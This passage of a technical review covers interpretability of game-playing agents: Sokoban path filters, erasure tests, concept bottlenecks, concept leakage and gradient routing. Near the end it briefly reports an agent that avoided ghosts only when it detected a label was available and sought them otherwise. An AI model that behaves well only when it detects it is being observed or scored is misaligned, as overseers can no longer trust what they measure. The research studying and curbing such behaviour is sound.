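2. Filters in the recurrent layers copy a high value in a "right" channel to the next square along, so that paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker filters add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing the dead end.
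4. Where two routes for a box compete, filters between the channels let the stronger one suppress the weaker.

An explanation at this level lets researchers predict the effect of changing the weights. When the researchers set the filters between two competing directions to zero, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of filters in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

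Neither agent had labels, and nor did the CoinRun agent with its buzzsaw detector, so an agent can develop concepts that people understand and that guide its actions without them. Labels may still produce such concepts sooner. Bush and colleagues' agent trained on 250 million transitions, and its input already marked every box and wall, whereas a Doom agent has to recognise an enemy from a few pixels. Labels also let researchers choose the concept in advance. In Sokoban, researchers had to guess the right concepts or inspect every channel, and they never found a clear interpretation for 21 of the 96 channels.

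There is less reason to expect an agent to use a concept it learned from labels than one it learned from reward alone. The Sokoban agents developed their path features because those features helped them earn reward, whereas a label loss trains the network to represent a feature whether or not it helps.

### Interventions on features that an auxiliary loss created

Few researchers have tested whether agents use such features. Allchin's test is the closest to the Doom case. Editing the automaton's state changed the actions of seven label-trained agents as predicted far more often than random edits did. Of five agents trained on reward alone, on a different task, two responded no more than they did to random edits, and the most responsive changed its action as predicted in 47% of cases.

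Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, 2026) ran a more elaborate test on Fast-WAM, a robot policy that learned by imitation. Its auxiliary target was the future appearance of the scene, not a label from a simulator. They trained one copy to choose actions and predict the future, and another only to choose actions. A linear probe decoded upcoming changes in the scene better from the first copy, especially from its deeper layers.

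They then erased this information from the features that the action-choosing part of the network receives, leaving the rest of the network intact. This required removing 128 to 192 directions in each layer. The table shows how much the robot's actions changed, where 1 is the normal difference between two unedited runs with different random noise.

| Layers edited | Future information erased | Random directions erased |
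|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy barely uses the information that the auxiliary loss added. That seems right, though the policy appears to use a little of it, since erasing the future information had the larger effect in all five rows. Before looking for directions to erase, they subtracted everything about the future that the robot's current state and correct actions could explain. The test therefore excluded the information most closely tied to the action, which made a small effect more likely.

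Yet predicting the future had raised the policy's success rate from 81.9% to 97.6% on standard tasks and from 46.3% to 51.5% on versions with changes such as different lighting or camera angles. An auxiliary loss can therefore help an agent a lot even if the policy makes little use of the specific information it adds. This makes the Doom agent's doubled K/D ratio weak evidence that its decision to fire depends on an enemy feature.

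When Wang and colleagues added layers that passed the predictive features to the part that chooses actions, the same kind of erasure changed the actions markedly. The gain from predicting the future also rose from 5.2 to 15.6 percentage points on the altered tasks, so the policy had evidently been missing useful information.

The mismatch may be smaller in a Doom agent like Lample and Chaplot's, whose two tasks share only two convolutional layers. In Fast-WAM, which has 30 layers, the gradients of the two losses shared many directions in the early layers and became nearly perpendicular only in the deep ones.

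*Wiring Matters* (2026) reports another unused feature in robot policies. An auxiliary head learned to predict affordances (roughly, what the robot can do with an object), and its output fed into the policy through a connection whose weights started at zero. When the policy could already solve the task from its existing features, these weights never grew, so the head's output had no influence on the robot's actions. Training with the head still brought a small benefit.

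### Can a flexible enough mapping prove anything?

Researchers may learn little about the network even from a successful intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For Doom, the algorithm might be "check whether an enemy is visible, then fire if one is". The researcher needs a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. In the test, a form of activation patching, the researcher uses this mapping to copy one variable from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Researchers usually train the mapping to make these swaps succeed.

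Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm can be made to fit any network. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network and the algorithm both solve the task. In outline, the activations then identify the exact input, so the mapping can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by calculating the algorithm's answer and setting the activations to produce it.

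Their experiments show that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads that one of two people gave something away and must name the recipient. Flexible mappings achieved near-perfect scores even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

The main reply is to restrict the mapping. Linear mappings approached a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's ability did. Testing on new cases also helps, since even the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear mappings where there is reason to believe the network stores the feature linearly, but admit they cannot justify the restriction formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some researchers consider linear mappings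 too permissive and others too restrictive, and cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. A failed linear test therefore does not prove that a network lacks a feature or ignores it.

The objection does little to weaken the Sokoban results. Bush and colleagues used vectors of only 32 numbers per direction of movement, and they trained their probes to predict the concepts rather than to make the interventions succeed. They also tested the vectors on levels designed for the purpose. The edits to individual path channels needed no trained mapping.

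### An erasure test for the Doom agent

Nobody appears to have run such a test on an agent that learned to play from pixels with game-state labels. Testing the Doom agent would require training several copies with the enemy label and several without, all with the same architecture. The test should use only the fighting network, because in the complete agent a hand-written rule already makes behaviour depend on the detector.

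The engine can supply pairs of frames that are identical except that one contains an enemy. The frames leading up to each pair should contain no enemies, so that the LSTM's state carries no information about an earlier one. The researcher then trains a linear probe to detect enemies from the convolutional output on other frames, and erases the probe's direction from the copy of the output that goes to the LSTM. A second probe, trained on what remains, may still detect enemies.

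The test measures the firing gap, which is the agent's firing rate on frames with an enemy minus its rate on the matching empty frames. The numbers in this table are invented for an agent that fires in 80% of frames with an enemy and 20% of empty ones, a gap of 60 percentage points.

| Role of the first signal | Nothing erased | First signal erased | Second signal erased | Both erased | Random directions erased |
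|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 60 | 8 | 58 | 6 | 57 |
| Unused | 60 | 59 | 10 | 9 | 57 |
| Encoded twice | 60 | 52 | 50 | 7 | 56 |

If the agent uses the first signal, erasing it nearly closes the gap. If the agent ignores the first signal and the second controls firing, the gap remains until the researcher erases the second. If the network encodes the enemy twice and the policy can rely on either signal, the gap closes only when the researcher erases both. Erasing only the first signal would not reliably distinguish the last two cases. If the gap remains after both erasures, the network must represent the enemy in a form that the linear probes did not detect, because the paired frames differ only in the enemy.

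The reverse edit would make a positive result more convincing. If adding the enemy direction to the network's activations on a frame without enemies makes the agent fire, and adding a random direction of the same length does not, the signal is enough to trigger the action. Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network would guard against Sutter and colleagues' objection, because the edits should not produce the predicted change there.

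An agent trained without labels may fire all the time, as Lample and Chaplot's first DRQN did, so its firing rate will be the same whether or not an enemy is visible. The researcher should therefore also record how far the score for shooting exceeds the score for the best other action, since this margin can change when an enemy appears even if the chosen action does not.

If erasure has the same effect on both kinds of agent, reward alone was enough to make the policy use an enemy feature, and the label at most helped it develop sooner. If erasure affects only the labelled agents, the label gave them a signal for firing that the others lacked. If the labelled agents play better but don't use the signal the label created, the label helped in some other way, perhaps by improving the filters in general, and the auxiliary head's predictions would not explain well why the agent fires.

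## Policies forced to act through predicted labels

An agent with an auxiliary head can predict a label perfectly and still choose its actions without using that prediction. A researcher who wants the policy to depend on the labels can build that dependence into the network instead of testing for it afterwards. In a concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced for image classification in 2020, one part of the network predicts a set of labels, called concepts, and the rest receives only those predictions.

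### The same loss with different wiring

For a game-playing agent, the policy becomes

π(s) = f(g(s))

Here s is the image, g is the part of the network that predicts the concepts, and f is the part that turns them into actions. The loss that *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives for training such a policy has the same form as the joint loss for an auxiliary head, with the prediction errors for all the concepts added together as the label loss. The difference lies in the wiring. With an auxiliary head, the reinforcement learning loss acts on the convolutional weights w directly. In a bottleneck, its gradient has to pass through the predicted concepts ĉ:

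∂L_RL/∂w = ∂L_RL/∂ĉ · ∂ĉ/∂w

Reward can therefore change the convolutional layers only by changing what they predict. A researcher can also overwrite any concept directly.

The policy can still ignore a concept, because f can give it a weight of zero, but it cannot use any information that the concepts leave out. A Doom agent whose only concept is "an enemy is visible" could learn not to shoot in an empty corridor, but it would have no information about which way to turn when an enemy appeared. Even ten yes/no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 situations.

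### Robots playing tag

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, applied this design to a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders learn to stop them by tagging them at close range. The defenders' network receives every robot's position, velocity and orientation as numbers rather than as an image. The concepts it predicts are whether each opponent is in range, which strategy the attackers are following, which opponent to chase, and the direction and distance of each opponent.

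Another version of the agent had a residual channel, a set of unlabelled units that carry extra information from the input to the policy. This version had labels for only the first three concepts, not for direction or distance. The table shows how often the defenders won with two robots on each side. In the "corrected" columns, a program replaced any wrong concept value with the true one at every step.

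| Defenders | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.19 | – | 0.35 | – |
| All concepts, no residual channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Three concepts and residual channel | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, which made the predicted concepts unreliable. Once the program corrected these predictions, the agent with all the concepts won 19 of its 20 games. Its way of choosing actions therefore still worked on the real robots, and only its perception had failed. Forcing just the "in range" concept to be true made the agent tag far more often, as expected. The agent without concepts drove in circles and tagged constantly, much as the first Doom agent fired at nothing.

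The agent without concepts had no labels, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.19 does not measure the effect of the bottleneck alone. Zabounidis and colleagues did not train a third agent to predict the same labels on an auxiliary head. That comparison would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the bottleneck. They also used only two training runs for each simulated result.

### Learning from a few hundred labels

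Joint training needs a label for every frame the agent sees. That costs little when the game engine supplies the labels, but is impractical when people have to. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels by alternating between learning concepts and learning to act. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays the game, and the researchers keep a random sample of the frames (10% in most environments), because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
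2. Five separate concept predictors, trained on the labels collected so far, vote on each frame. If three predict an open door and two a closed one, the disagreement score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The frames with the highest scores go to an annotator.
3. The concept predictor g trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The researchers freeze g and train f on reward with PPO. The improved policy then reaches new situations, which supply frames for the next round.

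Ye and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with image input: balancing a pole on a moving cart (PixelCartPole), fetching a key and opening a door (DoorKey), crossing a small grid among moving balls (DynamicObstacles), and playing Atari Boxing and Pong. They compared it with a single-agent version of Zabounidis and colleagues' method, which trains g and f jointly with unlimited labels. The table shows averages over five random seeds, with rewards as a share of what PPO earned when given the true concept values.

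| Environment | Labels, LICORICE | Reward | Concept error | Labels, joint training | Reward, joint training | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 4 million | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 4 million | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1 million | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 15 million | 1.00 | 0.22 |
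| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 10 million | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The concept error is the share of wrong predictions, except in PixelCartPole, where it is a mean squared error. The error was at most 0.01 with joint training.

Alternating training did almost as well as joint training while using a tiny fraction of the labels. The agents still took between 1 and 15 million steps in the game, so it did not reduce the amount of play. Collecting labels over several rounds mattered most in PixelCartPole, where a single round cut the reward to 0.53. An unskilled early policy does not visit the states that a skilled one needs to recognise.

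In LICORICE, reward never updates the concept predictor, yet the agents scored close to the maximum. Joint training is evidently unnecessary when the labels contain everything the policy needs. The seven Pong concepts do, since PPO scored 21, the highest possible score, when given their true values.

An agent can earn a high reward even when its concept predictions are inaccurate. With 1,000 labels, the Pong agent earned 0.99 of the maximum reward although 65% of its concept predictions were wrong. Many of these errors may have been small, since a ball position that was off by one pixel counted as wrong. But because f trains on g's outputs, it can also learn to act well on values that are consistently wrong. The agent would then play almost perfectly, but its concepts would mislead anyone who used them to understand the game.

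Ye and colleagues also tested corrections during play. They added artificial errors to the predicted concepts, for example by changing each discrete value at random with a probability of 20%, and then restored the true values one concept at a time. Reward fell with the errors and recovered as more concepts were corrected. In DoorKey, correcting only whether the door was open could change the agent's next action. A program made the corrections, so the experiment did not test whether a person could supply them.

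### Labels from a vision-language model

The last column of the table shows the results with GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images, in place of the perfect annotator. It worked fairly well in the two grid worlds but failed in the other three environments. GPT-4o was poor at estimating the speed of the cart and pole, which requires comparing frames, and at choosing among the hundreds of possible positions in Boxing and Pong. Even in DoorKey, it was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

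GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so its failures are a poor guide to how well automatic labelling works now. The experiment still shows how label errors affect the agent. In DoorKey, the agent's concept error was 0.31, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.30, so training reproduced GPT-4o's mistakes instead of averaging them out.

### How a probability can carry a hidden message

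A bottleneck restricts the policy to the predicted concepts, but a predicted concept can contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this concept leakage. It arises most easily when the policy receives a probability such as 0.93 (a soft concept) instead of only yes or no (a hard concept).

Suppose a Doom agent has one soft concept, the probability p that an enemy is visible. Joint training might settle on p = 0.93 when the enemy is on the left and p = 0.97 when it is on the right. The policy can then learn to turn left if p is between 0.5 and 0.95 and right if p is higher. The detector's accuracy is still 100%, because every prediction is correct when rounded. If the two positions are equally common, the label loss in frames with an enemy averages 0.0515, compared with 0.0513 if p were 0.95 for both. The label loss therefore does almost nothing to stop p from leaking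 the enemy's position, while the reward encourages it.

A reader of these outputs would take 0.97 to mean that the agent is slightly more confident than at 0.93. Corrections would also fail confusingly, because setting p to 1 would make the agent turn right wherever the enemy was.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

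Here y is the correct answer, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft ones, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing only that an enemy is visible leaves one bit of uncertainty about which way to turn, and knowing p leaves none, so the concept leaks one bit.

Leakage is easy to produce in image classification. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using only images of other digits. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. Both true labels were "no" for every image, so they should have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. It could do so because the first network gave a seven and a two different probabilities of being a four, although neither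 is one. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the concept predictor projects the images onto a few directions, and its probabilities preserve some of the structure of the data along them.

Joint training can make the leak much larger. In another experiment, the task was to judge whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true yes/no values of those two scored 0.875 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, because its two soft concepts also carried information about the third number.

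Leakage tends to go unnoticed because it does not reduce performance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) detects it by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the predicted concepts give better results, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual design does not impose a real bottleneck. They add a penalty that discourages each unit from keeping information unrelated to its concept.

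### Hard labels and residual channels in agents

Hard concepts, which round each prediction to yes or no, would close the leak in the Doom example because 0.93 and 0.97 would both become "yes". They also block the reward gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves a rounded value unchanged. Training on reward therefore cannot make the concept predictor encode hidden information or improve its predictions.

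LICORICE uses hard values for all its discrete concepts, and its reward never trains g. This should prevent the kind of leak in the Doom example, but hard values can still carry unintended information through their errors. If a detector regularly mistakes health packs for enemies, the policy can learn something about health packs from the enemy label. Concepts with many possible values leave more room for this. The seven concepts in Pong have between 88 and 704 values each and could together carry up to 54 bits, compared with one bit for a single yes/no label. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images.

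Comparing true and predicted concepts could reveal leakage in agents too. If an agent plays better with predicted concepts than with the true ones, the predictions must contain extra information. Ye and colleagues' agents did no better than PPO given the true values, but this is weak evidence against leakage because most of the games left little or no room for improvement.

The tag experiment suggests that reward may sometimes be too weak a signal to teach an agent to pass useful extra information through its predicted labels. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the direction and distance concepts and provided no residual channel, the win rate in simulation fell from 0.83 to 0.23. The remaining concepts included probabilities that could have carried some of the missing information, as they did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, but evidently they didn't carry enough. A network trained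 on labelled answers gets a precise error for every example, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to discover through play that encoding extra information would help.

Adding a residual channel raised the win rate from 0.23 to 0.51, partly making up for the missing concepts. But it also gave the policy information that nobody could read or correct. On the real robots, correcting the three labelled concepts did not help the agent with this channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such a bypass as a direct route through which task-relevant information can influence the output.

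Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep the channel separate by making its values uncorrelated with the concepts, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its own square, even though it determines the square exactly. Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts remained predictable from other units after a similar procedure. They also found that an extra unlabelled unit did not reliably represent the missing concept, and that the labelled units still leaked information.

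### Choosing concepts that affect decisions

Since the policy cannot act on anything the concepts omit, the choice of concepts limits how well it can play. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, choose them automatically from a larger list. They measure the difference between two states by how much the value of any action differs between them:

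D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest such difference between two states that have the same concept values. Raman and colleagues show that the best policy based on the concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best possible policy.

In the one-monster Doom room, shooting is worth 100 when the monster is straight ahead and about 89 when it is two steps to the right. The label "a monster is visible" is the same in both cases, so ε is at least 11 if that is the only concept. Adding "the monster is straight ahead" separates the two states. The guarantee is of little use here, because with γ = 0.99 and ε = 11 it allows a loss of 220,000 points in a game where the best return is 100. The principle behind it is more helpful, namely that a concept matters if dropping it would merge situations that require different actions.

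The selection method samples states from play and looks for a fixed number of concepts such that as few dissimilar states as possible share the same concept values. Raman and colleagues tested it with six seeds on CartPole, a grid world, Pong, Boxing and a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, keeping a quarter of the available concepts. When the policy received true concept values, the method beat random selection and two simpler rules in four of the five environments. Its reward was 159% higher than the best alternative's in CartPole but only 5% higher in Boxing, and it did poorly in Pong. When networks had to predict the concepts from images, the method was best or close to best in all four environments tested.

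Agents with too few concepts performed poorly. The CartPole agent could not score above 38 on a scale from 0 to 100 with two concepts, but it reached 77 with three concepts and predictors that were 95% accurate. In the grid world, more accurate predictors made the agent learn faster, while more concepts raised the level of performance it could eventually reach. The method also needs estimates of Q-values, which in practice means first training an ordinary agent. It can therefore make an existing policy easier to inspect, but it does not reduce the training needed to learn a game from scratch.

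### Concepts that nobody labelled

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, uses clusters instead of labels. The method sorts the outputs of a trained agent's convolutional encoder into 64 clusters, then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. In 500 positions on a seven-by-seven Go board, Pravetz replaced the cluster number with each of five alternatives in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases.

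Much of this result follows from the policy's design, because its only input is a cluster number. The test shows that different clusters often lead to different moves, but not that the clusters correspond to ideas a Go player would recognise. A more informative test, which replaced the moves for one cluster at a time with random ones, showed that how often an agent uses a concept is a poor guide to its importance. Randomising the moves for a cluster that covered 15.4% of positions reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%, whereas doing so for the most common cluster, which covered 33%, reduced it only to 90.6%.

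Even the win rates need careful interpretation. One of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games although its encoder put every position in the same cluster, so the agent was following a fixed strategy regardless of the board. The clusters also depended on the random seed. Three runs on the same data had an agreement score of only 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical clusters.

In Breakout, the same method reduced the agent's reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz attributes this to the clusters grouping frames that look alike but require opposite actions because the ball is moving differently. Game-state labels avoid this problem if someone includes the ball's velocity among them. They also already have names, whereas a person has to study the positions in each cluster and guess what they have in common.

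### Do people benefit from concepts?

Most of the agent experiments assume without testing that readable concepts are useful to people. The best evidence comes from classification. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 others to distinguish two species of sparrow. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts and see the answer update.

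| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, seeing the concepts gave no statistically significant advantage over seeing only the answer. About 35% of the people who could adjust the concepts never did. Those who did adjust them reached 86% on the sparrows, significantly better than people who saw only the answer, but they may have been more motivated. The same comparison showed no benefit for emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more open to interpretation.

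Bogani and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used games, but with only 13 to 15 people per condition. In one, concept-based explanations helped people improve at two games, although the explanations did not come from a bottleneck. The other used a Blackjack task and provided some evidence that adjusting the concepts helped, particularly when the model was less accurate.

Correcting an agent during play would be much harder than correcting a classifier. In a game as fast as Doom, no one could check a list of concepts before every action. A person could more realistically examine a recording after a failure to see whether the agent misperceived the situation or chose a bad action. None of these studies tested this approach.

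### Confining what the network learns to chosen units

Gradient routing is a middle course between an auxiliary head, whose label the policy may ignore, and a bottleneck, which denies the policy everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use labels to decide which parts of a network learn from each example. If a is an activation and m is a mask with a value of 0 or 1, the layer outputs

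x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks its gradient. The output is always a, so the network computes exactly what it would have computed without the mask. During training, however, the gradient passes only where m is 1.

In one experiment, an agent in a five-by-five grid learned to reach two kinds of square, called diamonds and ghosts, although the researchers wanted it to reach only diamonds. Only some episodes were labelled, with the kind of square the agent had reached. The network had two modules and a gate that mixed their outputs. Labelled episodes that ended at a diamond updated one module, those that ended at a ghost updated the other, and unlabelled episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module, which made the agent head for diamonds.

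With labels for 5% of cases, routing worked about as well as the alternatives with six times as many. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when it could detect that a label was available and to seek them out when no label was available. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing works with few labels because of absorption. Once a module has learned something useful from labelled examples, it also contributes to predictions on unlabelled ones, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

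*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained with reinforcement learning. It adds two small sets of weights to the model. When the training process detects unintended behaviour, it blocks updates to the first set and doubles updates to the second. The model can then run without the second set.

A researcher training a Doom agent could let frames with a visible enemy update only a chosen group of convolutional channels. The policy would still have access to the other channels, and switching off the chosen group would test how much the agent's play depended on that group. Cloud and colleagues divided the features of an image classifier in a similar way, but their game-playing agent received a symbolic grid and had no convolutional layers. They also found that the results depended heavily on which data they routed to which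 parts of the network. Enemies appear alongside walls, weapons and other objects, so channels that learned from frames with enemies might represent much more than enemies.
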